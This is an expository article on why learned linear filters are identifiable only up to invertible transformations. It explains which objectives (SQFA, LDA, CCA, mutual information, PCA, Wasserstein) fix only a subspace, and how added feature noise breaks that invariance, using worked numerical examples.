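# When Learned Linear Filters Are Not Unique: Invertible Transformations and the Interpretation of Features

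## Linear filters and what it means for data to determine them

A linear filter is a list of weights, one for each number in an input. Multiplying each input number by its weight and adding the products gives a single number, called a feature. Scientists and engineers use small sets of filters to reduce large inputs, such as images or recordings of brain activity, to a handful of features that keep the information a task needs. A computer usually learns the weights by searching for the set of filters that scores best on a training objective, such as how well the features separate pictures of different digits. With some objectives, many sets of filters reach the same best score, so the data do not determine which one the search will return.

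A four-pixel image with brightness values 9 and 7 in the top row and 3 and 1 in the bottom row can be written as the vector x = (9, 7, 3, 1). The filter f₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1) subtracts the bottom row from the top row and gives 9 + 7 − 3 − 1 = 12. The filter f₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1) subtracts the right column from the left and gives 4. A filter bank F is the matrix whose columns are the filters, and the features are z = Fᵀx, where Fᵀ is F with its rows and columns swapped. In this example, z = (12, 4).

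The same arithmetic applies to larger problems. *Supervised Quadratic Feature Analysis* (Herrera-Esposito and Burge, 2025) used a method called SQFA to reduce 1,024-pixel images of house numbers to between 2 and 16 features. With 16 features, a standard classifier identified the digit correctly about 75% of the time.

A filter has one weight per pixel, so we can display it as a picture. Among all images of a given overall strength, the one that produces the largest feature value has the same shape as the filter, so the picture is a kind of template. Neuroscientists compare such pictures with receptive fields, the patterns of light that drive a visual neuron. Herrera-Esposito and Burge compared filters trained to estimate speed from short videos with motion-sensitive receptive fields in visual cortex and found a resemblance.

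In research on language models, the input is a list of the model's internal numbers, and a filter on that list serves as a concept direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three meanings of "concept direction": a line along which pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ, a linear probe that measures whether the text is in French, and a vector that switches the output to French when added. Only the probe is strictly a filter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several meanings of "feature" in this field, including neurons, directions, entries of a learned dictionary and parts of circuits. In z = Fᵀx, a feature is a number that the filters output.

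Misreading a picture of weights can be harmful. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine a surgeon who uses the weights of a classifier trained on brain recordings to decide where to cut, and removes the wrong tissue. So it matters which properties of the picture come from the data, and which come from the method or from chance in a single training run.

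### Mixing the features

The sum and difference of the two example filters are f₁ + f₂ = (2, 0, 0, −2) and f₁ − f₂ = (0, 2, −2, 0). The original filters look like a horizontal and a vertical edge, but the new ones compare opposite corners and don't look like edges. On the same image, the new filters give the features 16 and 8. Half the sum of these is 12 and half the difference is 4, which are the original features, so the original features can be fully recovered from the new ones.

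In matrix form, the new bank is F′ = FG, where G has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the new features are z′ = Gᵀz. G is invertible, meaning that another matrix, here G/2, undoes it. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has no inverse because its second column is twice its first. Using it in place of G would make both new filters multiples of f₁ + 2f₂, and the second feature would always be twice the first. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent columns it has, which is two for G and one for the matrix with no inverse.

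The span of a bank is the set of all weighted sums of its filters. In the example, it is a plane in the four-dimensional space of images. Two banks of m independent filters have the same span exactly when they are equal up to an invertible map. Mixing by an invertible G never changes the span. Conversely, if two such banks have the same span, each filter of the second is a weighted sum of filters of the first, and those weights form the columns of a matrix G. This G must be invertible, since otherwise the second bank would have a smaller span.

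An orthogonal map Q is an invertible map that preserves lengths and angles, that is, a rotation or a reflection. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is orthogonal. It turns the features (12, 4) into (10.4, −7.2), and the squared length stays 160. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) is invertible but not orthogonal. It turns the same features into (12, 16), which raises the squared length to 400.

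Training objectives usually depend on how the features vary over many images. The features' covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The second-moment matrix Ψ averages the same products without first subtracting the mean μ, so Ψ = Σ + μμᵀ. For example, if μ = (1, 2) and Σ has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), then Ψ has rows (4, 3) and (3, 6). For a filter bank F, Σ = FᵀΦF, where Φ is the covariance matrix of the pixels, so a program can compute Φ once and then find Σ for any filter bank without going back to the images.

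Mixing replaces the covariance matrix Σ with GᵀΣG. With the sum-and-difference G, the new matrix has rows (7, 1) and (1, 3), so the variances change even though the information does not. Whether the score also changes depends on how the objective uses these matrices.

### Changing the coordinates of the inputs

Changing how the inputs are recorded also changes the weights, and this is easy to confuse with mixing. Suppose we store Ax instead of x, for some invertible matrix A, and keep the features the same. The filters then become A⁻ᵀF, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, because (A⁻ᵀF)ᵀAx = FᵀA⁻¹Ax = Fᵀx.

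A two-channel example from Haufe and colleagues shows how much an invertible transformation can change a filter's weights. The first channel records a brain signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, and the second records the distractor alone. The filter (1, −1) subtracts the second channel from the first and recovers the signal. If the recording software instead stores this difference as the first channel and leaves the second unchanged, A has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the filter becomes (1, 0). The feature is the same for every recording, but the weight on the second channel has changed from −1 to 0.

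Mixing multiplies F on the right, which changes the features and their covariance Σ but not the inputs. A change of input coordinates multiplies F on the left and leaves every feature, and hence Σ, unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the same distinction for the internal representations of neural networks in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*.

"When Learned Linear Filters Are Not Unique" also points out that analysts often treat a filter and a difference between two inputs as the same kind of object, because both are lists of equal length and software stores them alike. But a difference, such as the gap between the average images of two classes, changes like the inputs themselves, from v to Av, while a filter changes by the inverse transpose, from w to A⁻ᵀw. The two rules coincide when A is orthogonal, since then A⁻ᵀ = A, but not in general. A close match between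 a filter and a class difference may therefore depend on the units used to store the data.

### What "identifiable" means

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of data. Learned filters need a slightly different definition, because they are found by optimising a score, and many filter banks may achieve the same best score. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable one. A representation is identifiable up to a class of maps if any two solutions that minimise the expected loss over the whole distribution of data are related by a map in the class. This definition assumes unlimited data and a perfect search. For filter banks, it means that whenever F and F′ are both optimal, F′ = FG for some G in the class.

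This is a claim about the whole set of optimal solutions. One training run yields one filter bank, and inspecting that bank can't show how many others would have scored as well. Nelson and colleagues also allow a tolerance ε, so solutions need to agree only approximately, which is more realistic for large models.

The smaller the class, the more the data have settled. The table runs from the weakest case to the strongest.

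| Optimal banks agree up to | Example of G (rows) | What all of them share |
|---|---|---|
| any invertible map | (1, 1), (0, 1) | the span, and which images receive equal features |
| rotation or reflection | (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) | also the distances and angles between the feature vectors of different images |
| order and sign | (0, −1), (1, 0) | also the picture of each filter, apart from a swap of light and dark |
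| nothing (fully unique) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | everything, including which filter comes first |

The rows differ greatly in how much they leave undetermined. For 16 filters, an invertible map has 256 free parameters and a rotation has 120. Order and sign leave only finitely many alternatives, eight for two filters. Nelson and colleagues regard this last ambiguity as generally impossible to resolve, since nothing determines whether a coordinate for horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left. It also matters little to someone looking at pictures of the filters. A rotation matters more because it can turn two edge filters into two corner filters, even though it preserves every distance between images in feature space.

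Some results fall between the rows of the table. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes recovery by blocks, where the solution determines which variables belong together but variables within a block can still be mixed. For example, four filters might divide reliably into a pair for orientation and a pair for motion, while the individual filters in each pair remain undetermined.

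### Consistency and correctness

Agreement between solutions does not show that they correspond to anything real. Nelson and colleagues call agreement across training runs statistical identifiability, and agreement with a true underlying cause structural identifiability. They trace the first idea to mathematical statistics and the second to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether observed data could have come from only one structure.

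Their example of a unique fit that doesn't match the process behind the data is a straight line fitted to a curve. Let x be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let y = x². The least-squares line is y = x − 1/6, and everyone with enough data will find it. Its slope and intercept are unique, but the process that produced the data has neither. The fit recovers only the line nearest to the true curve. Similarly, a learned filter can be the same in every run because the objective has one best answer, yet match no separate cause in the world.

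Conversely, if every solution differs from the truth only by a map in some class, such as rotations, then any two solutions differ from each other only by a map in that class.

A learned representation can be correct to different degrees. *Properties from Mechanisms* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2021) defines identifiability relative to a true encoder, the function that would recover the hidden variables from the observations. In its main example, the observations are images of bouncing balls, and the hidden variables include the balls' positions and velocities. If the laws of motion hold equally well in metres and in inches, a learner given only those laws can recover the variables only up to a choice of units. For supervised learning, *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that a representation with enough dimensions recovers the true variables as linear mixtures, and that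 separating the individual variables requires further constraints.

Readers have to check which sense of identifiability an author intends. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) includes recovery of the true factors in its definition, and reports that identifiability of learned features is now considered a prerequisite for interpreting them reliably. It also finds that every common metric for this recovery fails in at least one ordinary setting, with some scores high when the factors were not recovered and others low when they were. These metrics need the true factors for comparison, which are seldom available outside synthetic data. Consistency is easier to check because it only requires training the model again and comparing the results.

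### A test for properties of the picture

A predictor consists of a representation followed by a step that produces the output. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, states that the predictor's behaviour determines a property of the representation exactly when that property is the same for every admissible representation that yields the same predictor. By the same argument, a property of learned filters comes from the data and the objective if every optimal filter bank has it.

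The data may not determine even the span if the number of filters isn't fixed. Sevetlidis adds an extra quantity to a representation that the output step does not use, so no prediction changes. Similarly, adding a third filter with zero weight in the classifier enlarges the span of a filter bank without changing any predictions.

Suppose the number of filters is fixed at two and the objective determines only their span, the plane of f₁ and f₂. Each filter's weights add up to zero, as do those of any weighted sum of the two, so brightening the whole image evenly doesn't change the features of any optimal bank. Both filters also give zero on the checkerboard (1, −1, −1, 1), and so does every weighted sum of them. Every optimal bank has these two properties, so the data determine them. But the first filter detects a horizontal edge in one optimal bank and not in the bank that compares corners,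 so the data don't determine whether it is an edge detector.

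## Why some objectives determine only the subspace

The two-filter example above assumed that the objective determines only the span of the filters. This can be proved for several widely used objectives, and the proof for SQFA takes a few lines. SQFA learns filters intended to make the features of different classes, such as pictures of different digits, as easy to tell apart as possible. Herrera-Esposito and Burge model the features of each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, compute a distance between every pair of classes, and search for the filters that maximise the sum of these distances. In the simplest version, every class has mean zero, so its second-moment matrix Ψᵢ describes it completely.

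### The proof for classes with mean zero

For any weighted sum of the features, wᵀz, the ratio R(w) = wᵀΨᵢw / wᵀΨⱼw divides its mean square in class i by its mean square in class j. A ratio far from 1 means that the typical size of the weighted sum differs between the classes. The stationary points of R, including its maximum and minimum, are the solutions v of Ψᵢv = λΨⱼv. These vectors are the generalized eigenvectors of the two matrices, and the numbers λ are the m generalized eigenvalues, as many as there are features.

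The affine-invariant distance between the classes is d = √(Σ log²λₖ). It is zero when every ratio λₖ is 1, and squaring the logarithm makes a ratio of 4 count as much as a ratio of 1/4. For Gaussians with mean zero, d/√2 is the Fisher–Rao distance, which adds up how distinguishable neighbouring distributions are along the shortest path from one class to the other.

Now replace F by FG, where G is invertible. The features become Gᵀz, and the matrix of every class changes in the same way, from Ψᵢ to GᵀΨᵢG. Suppose that Ψᵢv = λΨⱼv, and let u = G⁻¹v, so that v = Gu. Multiplying both sides by Gᵀ gives

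(GᵀΨᵢG)u = λ(GᵀΨⱼG)u.

So λ is also a generalized eigenvalue of the new pair of matrices. The same argument with G⁻¹ shows that every eigenvalue of the new pair is an eigenvalue of the old one, so the two lists of eigenvalues are identical. The distance depends only on this list, and the objective is a sum of such distances, so FG and F have the same score.

Some objectives determine only the subspace because invertibly mixing the filters leaves their span unchanged. The original and mixed banks have the same weighted sums, so the most extreme ratio over those sums is also the same.

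### An example in three dimensions

Suppose the inputs have three coordinates and the two classes have the matrices Φ₁ = diag(4, 1/4, 1) and Φ₂ = diag(1, 1, 1). The first coordinate is larger in class 1, the second is larger in class 2, and the third does not distinguish the classes. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the filters that return the first, second and third coordinates, respectively.

With the filters e₁ and e₂, the feature matrices are Ψ₁ = diag(4, 1/4) and Ψ₂ = diag(1, 1). The generalized eigenvalues are 4 and 1/4, so the distance is √(ln²4 + ln²4) = √2·ln 4 ≈ 1.961.

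Now replace e₂ by e₁ + e₂, which means using the matrix G with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Ψ₁ now has rows (4, 4) and (4, 4.25), and Ψ₂ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The generalized eigenvalues solve

(4 − λ)(4.25 − 2λ) − (4 − λ)² = (4 − λ)(0.25 − λ) = 0,

so they are again 4 and 1/4, and the distance is again 1.961. The individual features have changed, however. On its own, the feature from e₂ has a ratio of 1/4 between the classes, while the feature from e₁ + e₂ has a ratio of 4.25/2, or about 2.1. SQFA keeps every filter at length 1, but this makes no difference here, because shortening e₁ + e₂ to length 1 is one more invertible map. Adding noise to the features would make the two scores differ.

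Only the plane of e₁ and e₂ reaches a distance of 1.961. The filters e₁ and e₃, for example, give the eigenvalues 4 and 1 and a distance of ln 4 ≈ 1.386. For any two filters, the larger eigenvalue lies between 1 and 4 and the smaller between 1/4 and 1. The distance reaches 1.961 only when they equal 4 and 1/4, which requires the plane to contain both e₁ and e₂. In this example, the data and the objective therefore determine the plane but not the choice of filters within it.

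### Classes with different means

When classes differ in both mean and covariance, the Fisher–Rao distance has no closed formula. SQFA replaces it with a lower bound, the Calvo–Oller distance, which is exact when the means are equal. To compute this bound, SQFA represents each class by Ω, the second-moment matrix of the features after appending a constant feature equal to 1. Ω has Σ + μμᵀ in the upper left, μ in the upper right, μᵀ in the lower left and 1 in the lower right. The Calvo–Oller distance is the affine-invariant distance between two such matrices, divided by √2.

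The earlier proof therefore carries over. Let H be the matrix with G in the upper left, 1 in the lower right and zeros elsewhere. It mixes the real features and leaves the constant feature unchanged. The product HᵀΩH has Gᵀ(Σ + μμᵀ)G and Gᵀμ in its top row of blocks and μᵀG and 1 in its bottom row, which makes it the matrix Ω for the mixed features. (Herrera-Esposito and Burge print Gμᵀ in the lower-left block, a slip that doesn't affect their result.) Since H is invertible, the generalized eigenvalues stay the same.

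To check this with a single feature, suppose it has variance 1 in both classes, mean 1 in the first and mean 0 in the second. Then Ω₁ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), Ω₂ is the identity, and the eigenvalues are 2.618 and 0.382. The Calvo–Oller distance is 0.962, slightly below the true Fisher–Rao distance of 0.980. Doubling the filter changes the first class's mean to 2 and both variances to 4, so Ω₁ has rows (8, 2) and (2, 1) and Ω₂ is diag(4, 1). The eigenvalues stay the same, and so does the Calvo–Oller distance.

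The true Fisher–Rao distance has the same invariance, and it also stays the same when a constant is added to the features. *Fisher-Rao distance and pullback SPD cone distances between multivariate normal distributions* (2023) describes the two changes together with matrices that have one more row and one more column than G. These matrices are like H, but with the added constants in the last column.

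### Objectives that depend only on information

SQFA is one case of a general rule. An invertible mixture z′ = Gᵀz carries the same information as z, so an objective that depends only on how much information the features carry about the class gives z and z′ the same score.

The clearest example is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the class y. The data processing inequality states that no computation on the features can increase it. The map from z to z′ therefore can't increase it, and neither can its inverse, so the two values are equal. *Estimating Mutual Information* gives another proof for smooth invertible maps, in which a change of variables multiplies the joint density and the product of the separate densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

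The same two-way argument applies to the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) points out that transforming the features can never lower this error. A map with no inverse can raise it. For instance, replacing a feature by its absolute value makes a class centred at +1 indistinguishable from one centred at −1. An invertible map leaves the error unchanged, because if the map raised it, undoing the map would lower it. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove this directly in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*. They train an invertible network that turns Gaussian features into synthetic images, then find the exact Bayes error for the images by computing it for the Gaussians.

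Both results cover nonlinear maps as well. With linear filters, however, only linear mixing turns one filter bank into another.

These theorems concern exact quantities, and estimates from samples may not be invariant. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) tested estimators of mutual information on forty tasks, many of them built by applying invertible maps to simple distributions. The maps preserved the true value, but the estimates often changed, even with 10,000 data points. A filter search that relies on such an estimate may therefore rank one bank above another with the same span because of estimation error. Classifiers also differ in whether they are invariant. Mixing the features doesn't change the decisions of quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), which fits a Gaussian to each class, but it can change those of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which depend on distances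 between feature vectors.

### Familiar objectives that share the invariance

The f-divergences, which include the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the total variation distance, measure the difference between two distributions by averaging a function of the ratio of their densities. Nielsen and Okamura (2026), in *Group invariance of f-divergences and the Fisher-Rao distance*, prove that every f-divergence keeps its value when the same invertible linear map G acts on both distributions. Applying G divides both densities by the absolute value of its determinant, so their ratio at corresponding points stays the same.

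Nielsen and Okamura's result implies that every f-divergence between Gaussians with mean zero depends on the generalized eigenvalues alone. Switching from one f-divergence to another can therefore change which subspace scores best, but it can't single out particular filters within a subspace.

The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two densities, and the closely related Bhattacharyya distance both follow this rule. For Gaussians with mean zero, the Bhattacharyya distance is half the logarithm of the fraction det((Ψ₁ + Ψ₂)/2) / √(det Ψ₁ · det Ψ₂). Mixing multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor, (det G)². In the three-dimensional example, the fraction is 1.5625 for the pair e₁, e₂ and for the pair e₁, e₁ + e₂, so both pairs give a Bhattacharyya distance of 0.223 and a Hellinger distance of 0.447.

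Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), an older method, assumes that all classes share one covariance matrix Σ. It maximises the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Σ⁻¹S, where S measures the spread of the class means. Mixing the filters with an invertible matrix G turns Σ⁻¹S into G⁻¹(Σ⁻¹S)G, which has the same trace. Herrera-Esposito and Burge show that maximising this trace is equivalent to maximising the sum of squared Mahalanobis distances between classes. A Mahalanobis distance is the gap between two class means in units of the spread within classes.

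People often confuse the LDA formula above, the trace of the quotient, with a second one, the quotient of the traces, tr(S)/tr(Σ). Cunningham and Ghahramani (2014) distinguish the two in *Linear Dimensionality Reduction*. Suppose two features have S = diag(4, 1) and Σ = diag(1, 1). The first formula gives 5 and the second gives 2.5. Making the first filter ten times longer leaves the first value at 5 but raises the second to 401/101, or about 3.97. The second formula therefore needs a constraint, and Cunningham and Ghahramani require the filters to be orthonormal (length 1 and at right angles to each other). The two formulas can also give different planes. In one of their simulations with three classes, the plane from the first formula mixed up two classes that the plane from the second separated better.

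Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes two sets of measurements of the same events, such as recordings from two brain areas, and learns a filter bank for each. It finds one weighted sum of each bank's features, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds the next strongest pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Researchers also use the resulting canonical correlations to score how similar two neural networks are. These correlations stay the same if we mix each bank by its own invertible matrix, because CCA searches over all weighted sums. Cunningham and Ghahramani propose a variant with orthonormal filters that skips the usual rescaling of each data set and lacks this invariance.

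Sufficient dimension reduction explicitly targets a subspace. It seeks a bank of filters F that is sufficient, meaning that once Fᵀx is known, the rest of x adds no information about y. *Fisher Lecture* (2007) notes that every invertible mixture of a sufficient bank is also sufficient, and concludes that the subspace is the natural object of interest. *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (2009) points out that a sufficient bank also remains sufficient when more filters are added, so many subspaces qualify. Statisticians therefore aim for the central subspace, which is the intersection of all of them. If only the average of y matters, a smaller subspace, the central mean subspace, may be enough. For example, when one filter determines the average of y and another determines how much y varies around it, the central subspace contains both filters, but the central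 mean subspace contains only the first.

### Objectives that lack it

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds features with as much total variance as possible. If the data have covariance diag(4, 1/4, 1), the filters e₁ and e₂ capture a total variance of 4.25, while e₁ and e₁ + e₂ capture 8.25. Both pairs span the same plane, so the extra variance comes only from counting e₁ twice. PCA prevents this by requiring orthonormal filters. Within the plane, only rotations and reflections keep the filters orthonormal, and Cunningham and Ghahramani show that these leave the total variance unchanged. So PCA also doesn't determine individual filters unless a further rule selects them, such as sorting them by variance. If a second matrix is free to reconstruct the inputs from the features, as in a linear autoencoder, any invertible transformation of the filters leaves the best achievable reconstruction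 error unchanged.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the probability mass of one class must move to match the distribution of the other. It uses ordinary distances between feature vectors, so doubling all the features doubles it. In the three-dimensional example, it is 1.118 for the pair e₁, e₂ and 1.328 for the pair e₁, e₁ + e₂.

The Wasserstein distance can even be larger when one of the filters is useless. Using e₁ twice gives a distance of 1.414, more than using e₁ and e₂ together, although the second copy of e₁ adds no information. When Herrera-Esposito and Burge trained a version of SQFA with this distance, they had to make the filters orthonormal to keep them from becoming linearly dependent. With two of these filters on the house-number images, QDA identified 33.2% of digits correctly, compared with 39.8% with two standard SQFA filters.

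| Objective | Changes to the filters that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| Affine-invariant, Fisher–Rao and Calvo–Oller distances | any invertible map |
| Bhattacharyya and Hellinger distances, Kullback–Leibler divergence | any invertible map |
| Mutual information with the class, Bayes error | any invertible map |
| LDA, trace of the quotient | any invertible map |
| Canonical correlations | any invertible map, chosen separately for each bank |
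| Sufficiency for predicting y | any invertible map |
| LDA, quotient of the traces | rotations, reflections and rescaling all filters equally |
| Total variance (PCA) | rotations and reflections |
| Wasserstein distance | rotations and reflections |

Objectives not in the table are easy to test numerically. Cunningham and Ghahramani suggest multiplying a filter bank by various rotations and checking whether the score changes. Using random invertible matrices instead of rotations tests for the stronger property of invariance to all invertible transformations.

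Objectives with the same invariance can select different subspaces. The SQFA tutorial *Feature selection* uses six-dimensional data with three classes. In the first two dimensions, the classes have the same mean but differently oriented covariances. In the next two, their means differ slightly, and in the last two, the classes are identical but have high variance. SQFA selects the first pair of dimensions, LDA the second and PCA the third. When the tutorial makes the differences in means five times larger and reduces the variance around them, SQFA selects the second pair instead. The learned subspace therefore depends on both the data and the objective.

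### When the subspace is not unique either

The invariance proof shows that if F is optimal, so is every FG. It doesn't show that every optimal bank has this form, because two different subspaces may tie for the best score.

This happens in the three-dimensional example if we learn one filter instead of two. Both e₁, with a ratio of 4, and e₂, with a ratio of 1/4, give a distance of ln 4, so they tie. If the third entry of Φ₁ is 1/4 instead of 1, ties also occur with two filters. Every plane that contains e₁ then reaches the best distance, 1.961, and so does the plane spanned by e₂ and e₃.

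A subspace can also include directions that carry no information about the classes. If Φ₁ = diag(4, 1, 1), only the first coordinate distinguishes the classes, and a second filter can point in any other direction without affecting the score. LDA has this problem whenever there are at least as many filters as classes, because the means of c classes differ along at most c − 1 independent directions. Herrera-Esposito and Burge therefore report no LDA result for 16 filters on their ten digit classes.

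The central subspace may not exist. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) explains that the intersection of all sufficient subspaces is sometimes not sufficient itself. For example, let the point (x₁, x₂) lie on a circle of radius 1 and let y be x₁² plus independent noise. Knowing x₁ is enough to predict y as well as possible, and so is knowing x₂, because x₁² = 1 − x₂². But the x₁ and x₂ axes share only the zero vector, which gives no information about y. According to the tutorial *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021), the conditions that rule out such cases are weak.

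The search may stop before it reaches the best subspace. Herrera-Esposito and Burge trained SQFA ten times from random starting points. In most settings the accuracy hardly varied, but with two filters on handwritten digits, the 10th and 90th percentiles of accuracy were 8.2 percentage points apart. They attribute most of the larger gaps to a few runs that ended in a poor local optimum. Since mixing the filters doesn't affect QDA, runs that differ in QDA accuracy must have found different subspaces.

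### Filters chosen by convention

Software has to return a specific filter bank, even when the objective determines only the subspace the filters span. Some programs return whichever bank the search reached. Others use a rule to choose one, and the result looks equally definite in every run.

*Efficient estimation in sufficient dimension reduction* (2013) uses a rule that mixes d filters until their first d rows form the identity matrix. This removes exactly the freedom to mix. For 16 filters on 1,024 pixels, the rule fixes 256 of the 16,384 weights, matching the 256 parameters of G, and leaves 16,128 free. On the four-pixel example, it turns the two edge filters into the corner filters (1, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1, 0). Every run would return this pair, but that consistency would come from the rule rather than the images.

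For two classes, the generalized eigenvectors are a more natural choice. Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2013), in *Discriminative Features via Generalized Eigenvectors*, use them as filters, scaled so that each feature has mean square 1 in one of the two classes. In the three-dimensional example, this rule returns e₁ and e₂ (up to sign) from either bank. Karampatziakis and Mineiro also prove that an invertible change of the input coordinates leaves the resulting features unchanged, which is not true of PCA. But each pair of classes has its own eigenvectors, so with three or more classes, usually no single set suits every pair.

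### Comparing two subspaces

Comparing filters one by one can hide that two banks are equivalent. In the four-pixel example, each edge filter has a cosine similarity of 0.71 or −0.71 with each corner filter. This suggests only a partial match, but the two pairs of filters span the same plane.

The projection matrix P = F(FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀ avoids this problem. It sends every input to the nearest point in the subspace. Replacing F with FG leaves P unchanged because G and its inverse cancel. The edge filters and the corner filters both give the matrix with rows (½, 0, 0, −½), (0, ½, −½, 0), (0, −½, ½, 0) and (−½, 0, 0, ½). Some work on sufficient dimension reduction, such as *Test function* (2011), describes the reduction by its projection, which doesn't require choosing particular filters.

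If two projection matrices differ, principal angles measure how far apart their subspaces are. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal banks with the same spans as the original two. The singular values are the factors by which Q₁ᵀQ₂ stretches space along its main directions.

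In three dimensions, the plane of e₁ and e₂ compares with three others as follows:

| Second plane | Principal angles | Squared difference of the projection matrices |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ and e₁ + e₂ | 0° and 0° | 0 |
| e₁ and e₂ + e₃ | 0° and 45° | 1 |
| e₁ and e₃ | 0° and 90° | 2 |

The last column shows the sum of the squared entries of P₁ − P₂, which always equals twice the sum of the squared sines of the angles.

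Intermediate values have to be compared with a baseline. For two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 1,024-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles average only 16/1,024, or about 0.016, so a much higher average is unlikely to be chance. The angles also depend on the units of the inputs. Two subspaces that coincide do so in any units, but rescaling some pixels can change a 45° angle to almost any angle between 0° and 90°.

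## What added noise does to the choice of filters

Filters can be mixed freely because replacing F by FG turns every class's feature matrix from Ψ into GᵀΨG. In practice, Herrera-Esposito and Burge add a small constant σ² to the variance of every feature, as if each filter's output carried some random noise. They do this because a computer can't reliably invert a covariance matrix when some weighted sum of the features has almost no variance. But with the constant added, replacing F by FG no longer generally transforms the matrix in this way, so two filter banks with the same span can have different scores.

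### The SQFA algorithm

SQFA needs the mean and covariance Φᵢ of the pixels in each class, the number of filters m and the noise variance σ². It starts from a random matrix with m columns and repeats these steps:

1. Divide each column by its length to get a bank F of filters of length 1.
2. For each class, compute the mean of the features and their covariance, Σᵢ = FᵀΦᵢF + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix.
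3. Build the matrix Ωᵢ, which combines the mean and covariance by appending a constant feature.
4. Add up the affine-invariant distances between the Ω matrices of all pairs of classes.
5. Adjust the columns to increase this sum, using L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from successive gradients.

The search stops when a step changes the sum by less than one millionth. SQFA is fast because the largest matrices it inverts are only slightly bigger than m by m. It learned eight filters from synthetic data with 20,000 dimensions in about three minutes on a laptop.

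For classes with mean zero, the third step is unnecessary and the feature matrix is Ψᵢ = FᵀΦᵢF + σ²I. The examples below use this version.

### Why mixing now changes the score

With noise, the bank FG has the feature matrix GᵀFᵀΦFG + σ²I. For the invariance proof to hold, this matrix would have to equal Gᵀ(FᵀΦF + σ²I)G, which expands to GᵀFᵀΦFG + σ²GᵀG. The two are equal only if GᵀG = I, meaning G is orthogonal. They differ because mixing noisy features also mixes their noise, whereas a new set of filters has fresh, independent noise on each output.

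In the earlier example, Φ₁ = diag(4, 1/4, 1) and Φ₂ = diag(1, 1, 1). Without noise, the filters e₁ and e₂ give a distance of 1.961, as do e₁ and (e₁ + e₂)/√2, which span the same plane. With added noise of σ² = 0.01, the first pair gives the matrices diag(4.01, 0.26) and diag(1.01, 1.01). Their generalized eigenvalues are 3.970 and 0.257, so the distance falls to 1.935. The second pair has eigenvalues 3.971 and 0.272, and its distance falls to 1.897.

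The length of the filters now matters too. With σ² = 1, the filter e₁ gives a ratio of (4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 2.5 between the classes. Making it ten times longer raises the ratio to 401/101, or about 3.97, and the ratio approaches 4 as the filter grows. The objective therefore has no maximum without SQFA's rule that every filter has length 1. That rule made no difference when there was no noise.

### Why noise gives high-variance directions an advantage

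Without noise, how well a direction separates the two classes depends only on the ratio of its variances in those classes. A direction with variances of 400 and 100 therefore separates them as well as one with variances of 0.04 and 0.01. Adding noise with variance σ² = 0.01 leaves the first ratio at almost exactly 4 but lowers the second to 0.05/0.02 = 2.5.

Noise can therefore break ties between subspaces. In the running example, the single filters e₁ and e₂ tie at a distance of 1.386 without noise. With σ² = 0.01, the distances are 1.379 for e₁ and 1.357 for e₂, because adding 0.01 is a proportionally larger change to a variance of 1/4 than to a variance of 4. With σ² = 1, they are 0.916 and 0.470.

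According to Herrera-Esposito and Burge, adding noise can help by discouraging filters that depend on very small variances, since estimates of those variances are unreliable. They also see a risk, because a low-variance direction may contain important information that the noise hides.

The effect of σ² depends on the scale of the data, since doubling every pixel value has the same effect as dividing σ² by four. The SQFA tutorial *Digit recognition with SQFA* therefore sets σ² relative to the data, at 5% of the variance of the third principal component. In the six-dimensional example in the SQFA feature selection tutorial, σ² is 0.01, as large as the smallest variance within each class. SQFA still selects the two dimensions where the covariances differ, because the variance along the long axis of each class is 0.7.

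### Noise in the inputs leaves the freedom intact

The result is different if we add the noise to the pixels before filtering. Isotropic noise with variance σ² changes the covariance of the pixels from Φ to Φ + σ²I. The covariance of the features is then

Fᵀ(Φ + σ²I)F = FᵀΦF + σ²FᵀF.

This is the ordinary formula with a different pixel covariance, so the invariance proof applies again and mixing leaves the score the same.

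For filters of length 1, noise added to the pixels and noise added to the features both increase the variance of each feature by σ². Pixel noise has covariance σ²f₁ᵀf₂ between the outputs of two filters, while feature noise is independent for each filter. If the filters are orthonormal, FᵀF = I and the two kinds of noise have the same effect.

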